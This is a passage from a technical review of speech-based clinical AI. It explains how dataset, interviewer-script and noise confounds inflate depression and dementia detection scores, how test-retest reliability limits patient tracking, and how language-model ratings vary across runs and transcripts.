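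One study combined five depression datasets (one English, one Italian and three Chinese) with 590 speakers in total. The share of people with depression ranged from 11% in one of the Chinese datasets to 52% in the Italian one. The study extracted six sets of features from every recording, keeping the pretrained models frozen, and trained a linear classifier on each set. The classifiers correctly identified which dataset a recording came from 97.5% to 99.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% for always guessing the largest dataset.

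They then tested depression prediction in two ways. Pooled cross-validation mixed the five datasets and tested on new speakers from all of them. Leave-one-corpus-out testing trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth.

| Features | Pooled AUC | AUC with the dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| eGeMAPS (handcrafted) | 0.629 | 0.475 |
| WavLM-Base | 0.675 | 0.467 |
| WavLM-Base+ | 0.680 | 0.472 |
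| HuBERT | 0.665 | 0.456 |
| XLS-R | 0.725 | 0.434 |
| mHuBERT-147 | 0.681 | 0.461 |

All six results disappear when the test dataset is new, although the pooled results look like weak but real detection of depression. Performance with the 88 eGeMAPS features fell too. Handcrafted voice features include loudness and the balance of frequencies, which depend on the microphone as well as the speaker, so knowing what each feature measures offers little protection against this confound.

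Such scores can arise even from a rule that ignores the sound entirely and scores each person by the share of their dataset with depression. Suppose a team pools 100 people from a dataset where 50% are depressed with 100 from one where 10% are. The pooled data has 60 depressed people and 140 others, which makes 8,400 pairs of one depressed person and one person without depression.

- In 50 × 90 = 4,500 pairs, the depressed person comes from the first dataset and the other person from the second, so the rule ranks them correctly.
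- In 50 × 50 + 10 × 90 = 3,400 pairs, both people come from the same dataset. The rule ties them, and a tie counts as half, which adds 1,700.
- In 10 × 50 = 500 pairs, the depressed person comes from the second dataset and the rule gets the order wrong.

The AUC is (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400 = 0.74. Inside either dataset the rule is a coin toss. For any number of datasets, the general formula is

AUC = [Σ P_j N_k (where p_j > p_k) + ½ Σ P_j N_k (where p_j = p_k)] / (P N)

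Here P_j is the number of depressed people in dataset j, N_k is the number of people without depression in dataset k, p is the share with depression in each dataset, and P and N are the totals. For the five real datasets, the formula gives an AUC of 0.697. A WavLM-Base probe that received every recording did slightly worse, at 0.675. The same calculation produced the estimate, in the section on video, that the recording place alone would predict Parkinson's disease with an AUC of 0.81.

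Polak and colleagues warn against subtracting 0.697 from a model's score, because the figure measures how useful the dataset's identity could be, not how much a model used it. To test whether the probes used it, they shuffled the depression labels within each dataset, which removed the link between labels and speech but kept each dataset's share of depressed people. The pooled score still beat the held-out score by 0.060 on average for four pretrained models. The gap shrank to 0.003 and 0.023 when they pooled fewer datasets with more similar shares of depressed people.

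A gap of 0.060 is much smaller than the gaps of 0.21 to 0.29 that the pretrained models showed with the true labels. Another test suggests a larger effect. When the researchers dropped people until 19% of those in every dataset had depression, WavLM-Base's gap shrank from 0.206 to 0.023. Dropping a similar number of people without changing each dataset's share with depression left the gap at 0.209. But reaching 19% meant dropping about 45 of the 58 depressed Italians, and if their voices contained a real sign of depression, losing them would also have lowered the pooled score.

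So unequal shares probably explain between a quarter and nearly all of the gap. The rest could come from changes of language, speaking task and questionnaire, which make a new dataset harder even for a model that doesn't rely on recognising the dataset. Polak and colleagues also weighted the training data differently in the two tests, which makes the gap harder to interpret.

### Questions that give away the diagnosis

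DAIC-WOZ contains a confound in the interviewer's script. In these interviews, a hidden person chose each prompt for the animated interviewer, Ellie, from a fixed set of 191. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (*DAIC-WOZ*, 2024) trained one set of text models on the participants' words and another on Ellie's words alone. A graph-based model that relies on keywords reached an F1 of 0.85 with the participants' words and 0.88 with Ellie's. A fine-tuned language model reached 0.72 and 0.84, respectively.

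Ellie's words predict depression because her questions depend on the answers. If someone says they have been diagnosed with depression, she asks whether they still go to therapy and, if not, why they stopped. People who say they have not been diagnosed never get these questions. The fine-tuned model did as well with all of Ellie's prompts as with only the second half, which contains the questions about past mental health. With only the first half, its F1 fell to 0.60.

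The shortcut is real, but 0.88 greatly overstates how well it works on new interviews. The scores above all come from 35 interviews that many teams, including this one, also used to choose their models. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the test on the 47 held-out interviews, where the graph model scored 0.62 with Ellie's words and 0.59 with the participants'. The language model did worse with Ellie's words (0.53) than with the participants' (0.68).

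The strongest result comes from ANDROIDS, an Italian dataset in which the interviewers were told to say as little as possible. The language model scored 0.98 using only the interviewers' words and 0.79 using the participants' words. The graph model scored 0.97 using the interviewers' words, and it focused on requests to talk about family, work and the past week.

Part of that result may come from the transcripts. Watawana and colleagues had no interviewer transcripts for two of their datasets, so they ran speech recognition on the gaps between the participant's utterances. Speech recognition software can invent words during silence, and one printed excerpt has the interviewer saying "Thanks for watching!" during a conversation about emotions. Some of the "interviewer" text may therefore reflect how long the participant paused rather than the interviewer's script.

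Embedding only the patient's side of an interview excludes the interviewer's questions, but the patient's answers can still reveal them. For example, a long reply about stopping therapy carries much the same information as the question.

### Silence that predicts dementia

The Pitt corpus, in which patients and healthy older people describe the Cookie Theft picture, is the most widely used English collection for detecting dementia from speech. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. Liu, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on different parts of the recordings and tested it on new people.

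| Recordings | Everything | Silences only | Silences only, after noise removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt (English) | 97.2% | 98.9% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin, same picture | 81.0% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| ADReSSo (Pitt recordings, already denoised) | 77.7% | 61.3% | not tested |

The researchers joined each person's silences together and used no information about the length of each pause, so the model could not simply measure hesitation. It was probably using background noise. A model trained on the patients' speech also predicted the diagnosis with 83.1% accuracy from the interviewer's voice alone. Handcrafted features captured the same clue, with up to 87.6% accuracy on the silences.

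Denoising the recordings and evening out their volume lowered the accuracy on whole recordings from 97.2% to 82%, close to the Mandarin result. The 80.5% reported earlier for WavLM on PITT looks like a score on cleaned audio too, but the corpus exists in original and denoised versions, and many studies don't say which one they used.

Other datasets have the same weakness. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, trained classifiers separately on wav2vec 2.0 embeddings of full recordings and of their non-speech parts. On TORGO, a dysarthria dataset, the weighted F1 was 0.87 for full recordings and 0.90 for non-speech. Each score depends on only about three people, as in SpeechDx, but Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity*, report the same pattern from their own earlier work on TORGO and on UASpeech, the other dysarthria dataset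 in SpeechDx. The AUCs of 0.91 and 0.99 on those datasets, among the highest in SpeechDx, may therefore depend heavily on how researchers recorded the speakers.

Jouaiti and Ma's result for depression is uninformative. Models given the first second, the silences or the full interviews all scored 0.74, which is about what a model would score by labelling everyone healthy when four in five people are healthy.

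### Which check catches which confound

No single test covers everything, and each one has a blind spot.

| Check | What it exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each person in either training or test data | Speaker leakage | Anything all patients share, such as a room |
| Shuffle diagnoses person by person and retrain | The part of a leaky score that comes from recognising people | The same shared differences |
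| Compute the AUC of dataset, site or age alone | Unequal shares of patients across sources | Whether the model uses them |
| Hold out a whole dataset or site | Reliance on the source's identity | The reason for a drop, which may be a new language |
| Train on silences or on the interviewer's words | Room, microphone and question script | Differences in the speakers themselves, such as age |
| Add noise or echo to the recordings | Scores that shift with the acoustics | Whether the model used noise to begin with |

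Comparing the groups' average noise levels is not enough to tell whether noise affects a model's predictions. In ADReSSo, patients and controls did not differ significantly in measured noise, yet many predictions changed when Kopar and colleagues added noise. The effect was largest in HuBERT's first layer, where artificial noise flipped up to 51% of predictions, compared with 8% for echo. The practical effect is probably smaller, because diagnosis would use the middle layers, which detect dementia best. Shifting the embeddings in the direction that noise moves them also flipped up to 42% of predictions, and shifting them the opposite way reversed the effect.

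This shows that the classifier is fragile, but not that it relied on a confound. A classifier can learn real signs of dementia from fairly clean speech and still fail when there is background noise, such as a running tap. That fragility matters in a clinic whether or not the classifier also relied on a confound.

Matching the groups when assembling the data prevents some confounds. *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (2020) describes how the organisers of the ADReSS challenge chose 78 patients and 78 controls of similar age and gender, then removed steady background noise and evened out the volume. Groups matched on age and gender can still differ in the rooms where they were recorded. In the training set of the later ADReSSo data, patients and controls differed clearly on a measure of echo. In the test set the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction,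 so a model that relied on echo would lose accuracy there.

Cleaning the sound afterwards may not remove a confound. Amiri and colleagues deliberately created one by adding a different background noise to each of four emotions, such as kitchen sounds for one and park sounds for another. A small network trained on wav2vec 2.0 features of recordings with fairly loud noise reached 94.4% accuracy on recordings with the same noise, but only 28.2% on clean speech, where chance is 25%. When trained and tested without added noise, it reached 59.3%. They then ran the noisy recordings through speech enhancement software, and accuracy on the enhanced test recordings was as high as 85.4%. This is far above the 59.3% reached without added noise, so the software had left traces that still revealed the emotion.

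Adding the other emotions' noise to every training recording worked better. When the exact noise was available, accuracy was 45.8% on clean speech and 44.7% on noisy speech, so the model no longer relied on the shortcut, but it performed worse than one trained on clean recordings.

### What is left after the checks

Some scores stay above chance after confounds are removed. After denoising, Liu and colleagues' model still did 19 points better on whole recordings than on silences in Pitt, and 22 points better in the Mandarin recordings. On NeuroVoz, a Spanish collection of Parkinson's speech in which everyone was recorded with the same equipment in the same surroundings, Jouaiti and Ma got a weighted F1 of 0.75 from full recordings and 0.65 from silences. We would expect full recordings to score higher if the voice contains signs of the disease, but the test set had only about 22 speakers.

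Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, partly defend even the original Pitt recordings. They trained a small network on top of a frozen XLS-R model and tested it on 56 recordings from a separate English collection. Training on the noisy originals gave the best result, an F1 of 0.745 averaged over the two groups, and training on denoised versions usually transferred worse. A model that had learned mainly the Pitt noise would have failed on the new recordings. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their model, which may have made it easier for the model to learn the noise.

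For depression, Ishikawa and Duke held out each of the 275 people in the extended DAIC in turn. They combined text embeddings of the participant's words with a depression estimate from a language model, and reached an F1 of 0.723. The language model's input also included the interviewer's questions, so the script may have contributed a little to this result. Scores from text models were much higher on passages with many mentions of symptoms than on passages with few, while scores from audio models hardly changed. Much of the signal that remains in these interviews after a careful split therefore seems to come from people talking about their symptoms.

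There is less evidence for a signal in the voice itself. In DepFlow, Li and colleagues trained a network on top of WavLM to predict depression severity while suppressing the speaker's identity and the words, and it still had an AUC of 0.693. Such suppression is often incomplete. Yeh and colleagues' adversarial model, for example, still allowed 67% speaker identification, so some of DepFlow's performance may also come from recognising the speaker.

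## Reliability: whether the same person gets the same reading twice

A model may still separate depressed people from healthy ones after a team has dealt with the confounds. A clinician following a patient through treatment also needs to know how much the model's score varies when the patient has not changed.

Researchers use the word "reliability" for four different things:

- Repeatable computation means that the software gives the same output when it processes the same file twice.
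- Run-to-run consistency means that a prompted language model gives the same rating each time it receives the same transcript.
- Test-retest reliability means that an unchanged person gets the same score from a new recording, perhaps a week later.
- Device agreement means that two phones, rooms or transcription programs lead to the same score for the same speech.

A frozen model such as WavLM turns the same file into the same embedding every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers, because its weights never change and its calculation involves no randomness. This doesn't show that the embedding is a useful measurement, since a count of the bytes in the file would be just as repeatable. Test-retest reliability also requires similar results from different recordings of the same person. In next week's recording, the patient will use other words, and may sit further from the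 microphone or have a cold.

Software that always gives the same score for the same input may give a different one after an update. A clinic that follows patients for a year therefore has to keep the same versions of the model, the preprocessing and the transcription service.

### Measurement error and the smallest detectable change

Test-retest studies usually assume that a score is the sum of a person's usual level and a random error that differs each time. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance that comes from the usual levels:

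ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between people and σ_w² is the variance within a person. If σ_b² is 6 and σ_w² is 4, the ICC is 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6.

The standard error of measurement is the typical size of the error, in the same units as the score. Here it is √4 = 2, so a patient whose usual level is 10 will score between 8 and 12 about two-thirds of the time.

A change is the difference between two scores, and each has its own error. The variance of the difference is 4 + 4 = 8, so its standard deviation is 2.83, and 95% of the differences in unchanged people fall within 1.96 × 2.83 = 5.5 points. This is the smallest detectable change:

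SDC = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

In this example, a patient who drops from 14 to 9 may not have changed. If the group's average is 11.5, that drop moves the patient from about the 79th percentile to the 21st, which would look like a large improvement.

Researchers often label an ICC "moderate" from 0.50, "good" from 0.75 and "excellent" above 0.90, following Koo and Li (2016). The corresponding detectable changes, which the table gives in standard deviations of the scores, are less reassuring than these labels.

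| ICC | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.96 |
| 0.75 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 0.97 | 0.48 |

The ICC also depends on who takes part. If the standard error stays at 2 but a study tests only patients, whose usual levels have a variance of 2, the ICC falls to 2/(2 + 4) = 0.33. If the study also includes healthy people and the variance between people rises to 16, the ICC is 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8. The measure is equally precise in both samples, so a study should report the standard error along with the ICC.

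*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) reports an extreme gap between exact agreement and ICC. A language model scored 57 answers to medical cases twice under identical settings. It gave 88% of the answers the same risk level both times, yet the ICC was only 0.16. Its scores for agreement with medical policy matched slightly less often (84%), but their ICC was 0.83. The ICC for risk was probably low because almost all the answers had the same risk level. For example, if 49 answers got the common level twice, one got a rarer level twice and seven switched, exact agreement would be 88% but agreement beyond chance only about 0.16.

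### How measurement error weakens a correlation

Random error adds variance to a measure but doesn't make it vary along with anything else. It therefore lowers the measure's correlation with every other measure. The classical formula is

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Suppose patients' usual voice scores and usual levels of depression correlate at 0.7, and the voice score has a reliability of 0.6 and the depression questionnaire 0.8. A study would find a correlation of about 0.7 × √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.48.

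The formula also limits how strongly a model can correlate with a questionnaire. Since the PHQ-9's retest correlation is 0.84, a model with a reliability of 0.6 could correlate with it at no more than √(0.6 × 0.84) = 0.71, even if both measured exactly the same thing.

The ceiling holds only if the errors in the two measures are independent. A patient who records a voice diary and fills in a questionnaire on the same bad day will have errors in the same direction on both, and the observed correlation can then exceed the ceiling. So two same-day measures can correlate highly even if neither is steady from week to week.

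Random error affects sorting people into groups much less than it affects tracking one person over time. If two groups' usual levels differ by 1.5 standard deviations, an error-free measure has an AUC of 0.86. A measure with an ICC of 0.6 within each group still has an AUC of 0.79.

### Retest studies of speech and language

In the broadest recent test, *What is the retest reliability of computationally extractable speech and language markers?* (2026), volunteers recruited online talked freely and described pictures and cartoons over four sessions. Features of the sound and melody of speech had high test-retest reliability across all sessions, but measures of meaning, sentence complexity and the amount of speech had low reliability, even when people described the same material each time.

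Semantic features were unreliable individually but more reliable when combined. Factor analysis, which groups correlated features, found a group of semantic measures from BERT, a Google language model, whose shared factor had an ICC of 0.76. This is encouraging for embeddings, which also spread information over many numbers, but the output of a given probe may not be as reliable.

The volunteers' emotional and physical state explained almost none of the variation in reliability. This supports the stability of the features but makes them less promising for measuring mood. They may still respond to illness, because ordinary ups and downs in volunteers are much milder than an episode of depression.

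An older study, *Repeatability of Commonly Used Speech and Language Features for Clinical Applications* (Stegmann, Hahn and colleagues, 2020), found lower reliability for sound. It tested features from open-source software on healthy people, people with suspected frontotemporal dementia and people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively weakens the muscles. The median ICC ranged from 0.02 to 0.55 across three sets of tasks. The two studies used different features, people and tasks, so each result could be right for its own setting.

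Reliability depends on the number of recordings as well as the choice of feature. *Digital remote assessment of speech acoustics in cognitively unimpaired adults* (2024) followed healthy older people who recorded themselves on several days, then repeated the exercise. The ICCs ranged from −0.06 to 0.97. Pitch was the only feature to reach an ICC of 0.75 from a single recording. After averaging two recordings, five of the 11 features reached 0.75 when people described a different picture each time, three when they described the same picture, and one when they kept a spoken journal.

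Pause duration was among the features whose reliability stayed below 0.5 even with two recordings, both in the journal and for the repeated picture. This is unfortunate, because long pauses are one of the better-known signs of dementia and depression. Pause length probably depends heavily on what a person is talking about.

*A psychometric evaluation of digital speech-based markers of negative symptom severity*, a study of schizophrenia, set a low threshold for reliability. It looked for features that tracked symptoms such as reduced expression and motivation and had an ICC above 0.5 between different versions of a task. Four speech-timing features met both criteria for picture description, and three of them also did for journals. At an ICC of 0.5, a patient's score has to change by nearly two standard deviations before the change clearly exceeds the noise. These features may be useful for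 comparing groups but would rarely show a change in one patient.

### The embeddings themselves

There appears to be no published study that records people twice, when their state has not changed in between, and reports how well their WavLM embeddings agree. There is probably none for DINOv2 or LLaMA either. This is a large gap because stability is one of the six premises of the argument for transfer.

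The nearest evidence comes from much smaller networks. In *Learning Repeatable Speech Embeddings Using An Intra-class Correlation Regularizer*, Zhang, Jayasuriya and Berisha (2023) trained networks to detect dysphonia, a difficulty in producing a clear voice. They measured repeatability by averaging the intra-class correlation (ICC) of each number in the embedding, using recordings of people with ALS that no model had seen in training. The table also shows balanced accuracy on new speakers from the training database.

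| Features | ICC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be repeatable | 0.57 | 73% |
| Same kind of network without that training | 0.44 | 71% |
| Another neural network | 0.47 | 69% |
| ComParE (handcrafted) | 0.29 | 63% |
| Another set of conventional features | 0.02 | 63% |

The best network reached 0.57 only because the researchers added a penalty during training whenever a healthy person's embedding changed from one day's recording to the next. The repeat recordings came from mPower, a study in which people recorded themselves by phone. General-purpose models are trained without this penalty. WavLM learns to ignore background voices, but nothing in its training objective discourages it from representing the effects of a cold or a late night on the speaker's voice.

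Of the five methods, conventional features with an ICC of 0.02 had the highest accuracy on the training data, 89%, but their accuracy fell to 63% on new speakers. This fits the idea that noisy features give a classifier more ways to memorise its training set, though one comparison of five methods does not prove it.

The average ICC of an embedding's numbers may also be a poor guide to the reliability of a clinical score. A linear probe adds up many numbers, and adding can cancel out errors. It can also do the opposite. Suppose two numbers in the embedding each have an ICC of 0.9, and people's usual levels on them correlate at 0.95. If the probe uses the difference between the two numbers, most of what distinguishes people cancels out while the errors add up:

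- The variance between people falls to 2 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.09.
- The error variance rises to 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.
- The ICC of the difference is 0.09 / 0.29 = 0.31.

Probes on embeddings of a thousand correlated numbers can easily depend on such differences. A team therefore has to test the final score on repeat recordings, even if the embeddings are steady.

Researchers could test this with some existing datasets, without new recordings. In I-CONECT, the source of the second Emory study, staff talked with each older person four times a week. Researchers could compute separate DINOv2, WavLM and LLaMA embeddings for each conversation in the first week, run the trained classifier on each conversation, and see how well the four scores agree. The German voice diaries would allow the same test over longer periods, although the patients' mood may really change between weeks. With 39 people and two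 recordings each, an intraclass correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval of about ±0.2, which is narrow enough to tell a fairly steady score from a useless one.

### Reliability that comes from recognising the speaker

An embedding that mostly represents who is talking will give very similar readings for the same person a week later. The speaker leakage described in the section on confounds can therefore help a measure look reliable, just as it helps a classifier look accurate. The patient's room and microphone have the same effect if they are the same in both sessions.

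In *How Reliable Are Multimodal Signals of Conversational State?*, Chowdhury (2026) tried to separate a stable voice from stable behaviour. The data came from 53 pairs of people who did nine tasks together over Zoom, such as guiding each other around a map. Chowdhury tested reliability by comparing two tasks of the same type and difficulty, and averaging the results over map reading and reading comprehension. Chowdhury then repeated the test after normalising each speaker's values by subtracting the speaker's average over the nine tasks and dividing by the speaker's standard deviation.

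| Features | ICC | ICC after normalising each speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pitch | 0.97 | −0.06 |
| Spectral centroid (brightness of the sound) | 0.94 | −0.18 |
| Nine acoustic features, average | 0.58 | −0.11 |
| 21 language features, average | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| 14 interaction features, average | 0.19 | not normalised |

The average correlation of −0.11 for the acoustic features is about what pure noise would give. When a speaker's nine values have to average zero, a high value on one task forces the others slightly lower, so the values for any two tasks correlate at −1/8 (about −0.13) even if they are random.

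Chowdhury concludes that acoustic features measure the speaker's voice and not the state of the conversation, but the drop in ICC after normalising doesn't show that they miss the state of the conversation. The high raw ICC for pitch clearly comes from differences between people's voices. The ICC measures how consistently people differ from each other, and normalising removes those differences, so a large drop was inevitable. If a harder task raised everyone's pitch by the same amount, pitch would be an excellent sign of effort, yet its normalised ICC would still be near zero. Acoustic features also predicted how demanding people found a task slightly better than chance, so they contain some information about the situation.

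The interaction features include how unequally the two people share the speaking time. Chowdhury calls the interaction features "the only genuinely reliable signal" because their ICC stayed the same, but it stayed the same because Chowdhury did not normalise them. One partner may be more talkative on every task, which would make these features stable for the same reason as pitch. Their ICC of 0.19 is also low.

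Lexical diversity, the variety of words a person uses, had an ICC of about 0.04 in the study, yet it was the best single predictor of how much time pressure people felt. A feature can be almost useless for describing a person and still respond to the person's situation, which is what tracking a patient requires.

### What this means for following one patient

Suppose men's average pitch has a standard deviation of 20 Hz between people and 4 Hz within one person from day to day. The ICC is 400/416 = 0.96, which counts as excellent, and the smallest detectable change is 11 Hz. If an episode of depression lowers a man's pitch by 5 Hz, one recording from before the episode and one from during it will not be enough to detect the change. Researchers have to compare the smallest detectable change with the change that the illness causes, and a retest study of healthy people cannot measure the latter.

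Averaging several recordings is the simplest way to improve reliability. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings. In the example with variances of 6 and 4, averaging four recordings at each time point reduces the smallest detectable change from 5.5 to 2.8 points and raises the ICC from 0.6 to 0.86. These gains assume that the errors are independent. If someone has a cold all week, it affects every recording made that week, so averaging them helps less.

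*Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Keystroke Biomarkers in Parkinson's Disease* (2026) fits a model to each person's typing and uses a weight related to speed as a sign of the disease. The study uses no pretrained model, but its analysis is more complete than in most speech studies. Thirty-one people typed in two clinic sessions, weeks to months apart, and the ICC was 0.90.

Despite this excellent ICC, a single session could detect only changes equivalent to about 17 points or more on the motor examination for Parkinson's disease. Averaging two sessions would lower this threshold to about 12 points, and averaging four would lower it to about 8. The conversion to points assumes that the weight changes within a patient at the same rate as it differs between patients, which two sessions can't confirm.

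The 31 people included healthy people as well as patients, which raises the ICC without making the measure more precise. But some patients may really have got worse between sessions, which would make the error look larger than it is. The paper also reports that averaging the two sessions improved the correlation with severity to −0.720. That is stronger than the correlation for the second session alone (−0.715) but weaker than for the first (−0.740).

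Averaging over patients is even more effective than averaging over recordings. With a standard error of 2 points, one patient has to change by 5.5 points before the change is clear, but the average of 100 patients has to change by only about 0.55 if they all respond similarly. A measure that is too unreliable for a doctor to use with one patient may therefore still be useful in a drug trial.

A model that learned from differences between people may fail to track changes within a person even when its readings are not noisy. In the German diary study, for instance, much of the text embeddings' accuracy probably came from telling patients and healthy people apart, a distinction that stays the same from week to week.

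### Two devices and two transcripts

A patient's score should not jump because they buy a new phone during treatment, but there is some evidence that embeddings would. *Self-Supervised Speech Quality Assessment (S3QA)* (2025) measures sound quality as the distance between the WavLM embeddings of a clean recording and of the same recording with added noise or echo. This distance tracked the damage closely enough to predict how much the automatic transcripts of the two versions would differ.

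This makes WavLM useful for judging sound quality, but it also means that the same sentence gets a different embedding when recorded in a worse room. The clinical score changes only if the probe uses the numbers that changed. The experiment on dementia recordings in the section on confounds suggests that this can happen, since added noise flipped up to half of a probe's predictions in one layer. A direct test would be to record people on two phones at once and compare the final scores.

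If patients may change phones, a test of whether two phones give the same score should use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for absolute agreement rather than the one for consistency. If one phone's scores are always exactly 3 points higher than the other's, and the variance between people is 6, the consistency ICC ignores the shift and equals 1. The absolute-agreement ICC counts the shift as an error variance of 4.5 and equals 6 / (6 + 4.5) = 0.57.

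When a language model works from a transcript, the transcription software can change its reading. Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, had three open language models estimate anxiety and depression, each on a scale from 0 to 21, from short recordings of 111 people in Scotland. They compared the estimates based on human transcripts with those based on transcripts from three versions of Whisper, which got 9% to 10% of the words wrong. For Gemma-2, about 79% of the estimates stayed within one point of those from the human transcripts, and the average shift was between 0.5 and 1.0 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, at most 46% stayed within one point, and the average shift was as large as 2.1 points.

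Transcription errors did not always make the scores less accurate. Phi-4 treated "erm" as a sign of anxiety, but Whisper often leaves such hesitations out. Phi-4's scores had a correlation of 0.50 with the anxiety questionnaire when it used transcripts from the least accurate version of Whisper, and 0.47 when it used human transcripts. A clinic that later improved its transcription could therefore make this model's scores slightly worse.

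### Asking a language model again

A prompted language model's output is usually partly random, so its rating of the same transcript can change from run to run. Loweimi and colleagues ran each model on each transcript three times, keeping the usual degree of randomness because clinics would probably use it.

| Model | Run-to-run ICC | Correlation with questionnaire, human transcript (anxiety / depression) | Correlation, least accurate transcript (anxiety / depression) |
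|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.95 to 0.96 throughout | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.41 / 0.38 |
| Phi-4 | 0.89 to 0.93 throughout | 0.47 / 0.56 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 to 0.82 with human transcripts, 0.36 to 0.38 with the least accurate | 0.45 / 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.42 |

The formula for how measurement error weakens correlations roughly accounts for Llama's loss of accuracy. The correlations use the average of three runs, which is more reliable than a single run. For depression, the reliability of that average falls from about 0.93 with human transcripts to 0.65 with the least accurate transcripts. This should lower the correlation from 0.48 to about 0.40, and the actual figure was 0.42. For anxiety, the formula predicts 0.38, and the actual figure was 0.34.

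For Gemma-2, however, an ICC of 0.95 means that random variation between runs could lower a correlation by only 2.5%, so nearly all of the model's disagreement with the questionnaire has other causes. Turning off the randomness would make the ratings from any of the three models almost perfectly repeatable, but it would not add information about the patient. All three runs used the same transcript, so these ICCs do not show whether the same person would get a similar rating after talking for another two minutes on another day.

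Each model had to list words from the transcript that justified its rating, and the models agreed much less on these words than on the scores. Phi-4's and Gemma-2's anxiety scores correlated at 0.87, but across all pairs of models the lists overlapped by only 7% to 25%. Gemma-2 listed much the same words from run to run, but between 19% and 23% of the keywords Llama listed did not appear in the transcript. Clinicians therefore can't rely on such a list as an explanation of the score.

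A newer version of a model may not give more consistent readings. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) had Google's Gemini models rate users' states from text four times. Several measures had single-run ICCs between 0.93 and 0.99. But the personalisation measures were stable with Gemini 2.0 Flash and much less so with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average of four runs was stable with both. This suggests that clinics should repeat the reliability test after every update, and that averaging several runs is an easy precaution when results aren't needed immediately.

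### How reliable the diagnosis is

Random error in the labels lowers a model's apparent accuracy just as much as error in its scores. Labels in this field are much less certain than in ordinary speech technology. Ng and colleagues note that people can reliably produce the transcripts used to train speech recognition, whereas diagnoses of depression or mild cognitive impairment vary considerably.

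Jiang and colleagues cite the field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which agreement between clinicians (kappa) was 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder. If two clinicians each diagnosed depression in 20 of the same 100 people, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that both diagnosed it in eight or nine people, compared with four expected by chance. Jiang and colleagues attribute such disagreement mainly to differences in training, bias and interview style. In the trials, the two clinicians also interviewed each patient separately, so patients may have told them different things.

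If the label's reliability is 0.28, even a perfect measure of depression would correlate with one clinician's diagnosis at only about √0.28 = 0.53. Many studies nevertheless report very good agreement with clinical labels. One legitimate reason is that they use easier cases. In Jiang and colleagues' depression task, for example, the comparison group had never had a mental health condition. Clinicians agree more easily about such clearly different groups than about the borderline patients of an ordinary clinic, for the same reason that a wider spread of people raises the ICC. A model will probably be less accurate on ordinary patients than on these groups, partly because ordinary patients' diagnoses are less certain.

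Questionnaires are steadier, but not steady enough to confirm small changes. With a retest correlation of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 6 points, typical of the interview datasets, the PHQ-9 has a standard error of 2.4 points. The smallest detectable change is then about 6.7 points on a 27-point scale. A model that correctly detected a three-point improvement would often appear to be wrong, because questionnaire scores can change by that much when the patient's condition hasn't. This may partly explain why the personal models in the German diary study were so poor at detecting small week-to-week changes, although they used a different questionnaire. Researchers could reduce the problem by having patients fill in the questionnaire several times around each recording and training the model on the average score.

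## Generalisation to other sites, languages and groups of people

A score that is accurate and repeatable in one clinic can fail in another. Researchers use "generalisation" for several tests of whether a score still works in a new setting, some much harder to pass than others. For example, a team in Hamburg might train a probe on the voices of local patients and volunteers.

- If the team tests the probe on new people from the same study, the microphone, the room and the clinicians who supply the labels stay the same.
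- If it tests the probe at a hospital in Munich, the equipment, the clinicians and the mix of patients all change.
- If it tests the probe in Madrid, the language changes too. A new language nearly always comes with a new site, so a drop in accuracy may have little to do with language.
- If it splits the results by sex, age or education, it needs no new recordings. This checks whether a good average hides poor results for some groups.

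### Schizophrenia symptoms at ten sites

He, Kirdun and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting PANSS symptoms in schizophrenia spectrum disorders using speech only*, pooled recordings of 453 patients at ten sites, from Chile to China. The PANSS is a 30-item scale that clinicians use to rate schizophrenia symptoms, with each item scored from 1 (least severe) to 7. The team predicted scores on eight items that can signal a relapse.

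They cut the recordings into 6,664 segments of up to a minute and computed an embedding for each with mHuBERT, a multilingual version of HuBERT. They compared these embeddings with 119 handcrafted features across 16 kinds of model. The embeddings did better overall and gave the best model for six of the eight symptoms.

The team split the data by participant within each language, so patients from every site were in both the training and the test data. The main result therefore measures performance on new people from the same study, not on new sites or languages.

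He and colleagues emphasise that the errors were about 1.5 points or lower. They use the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. Whether 1.5 is low depends on how much the patients differ. The published R² makes it possible to work out the error from guessing the average for everyone:

error from guessing the average = model's error / √(1 − R²)

For delusions, this is 1.527 / √(1 − 0.176) = 1.68, so the model's advantage is about 0.15 of a point.

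A harder baseline is to guess each site's own average. The share of the variation that this explains is

Σ n_j (m_j − m)² / [Σ n_j (m_j − m)² + Σ (n_j − 1) s_j²]

where n_j, m_j and s_j are the number of patients, average score and standard deviation at site j, and m is the average over all patients. The paper lists these figures for every site (and for two separate groups of Chinese patients).

| Symptom | Model's error | Error from guessing the average | Variation explained by the model | Variation explained by site averages |
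|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 1.53 | 1.68 | 18% | 27% |
| Disorganised thinking | 1.11 | 1.34 | 32% | 25% |
| Hallucinations | 1.54 | 1.66 | 14% | 21% |
| Blunted affect | 1.03 | 1.21 | 28% | 16% |
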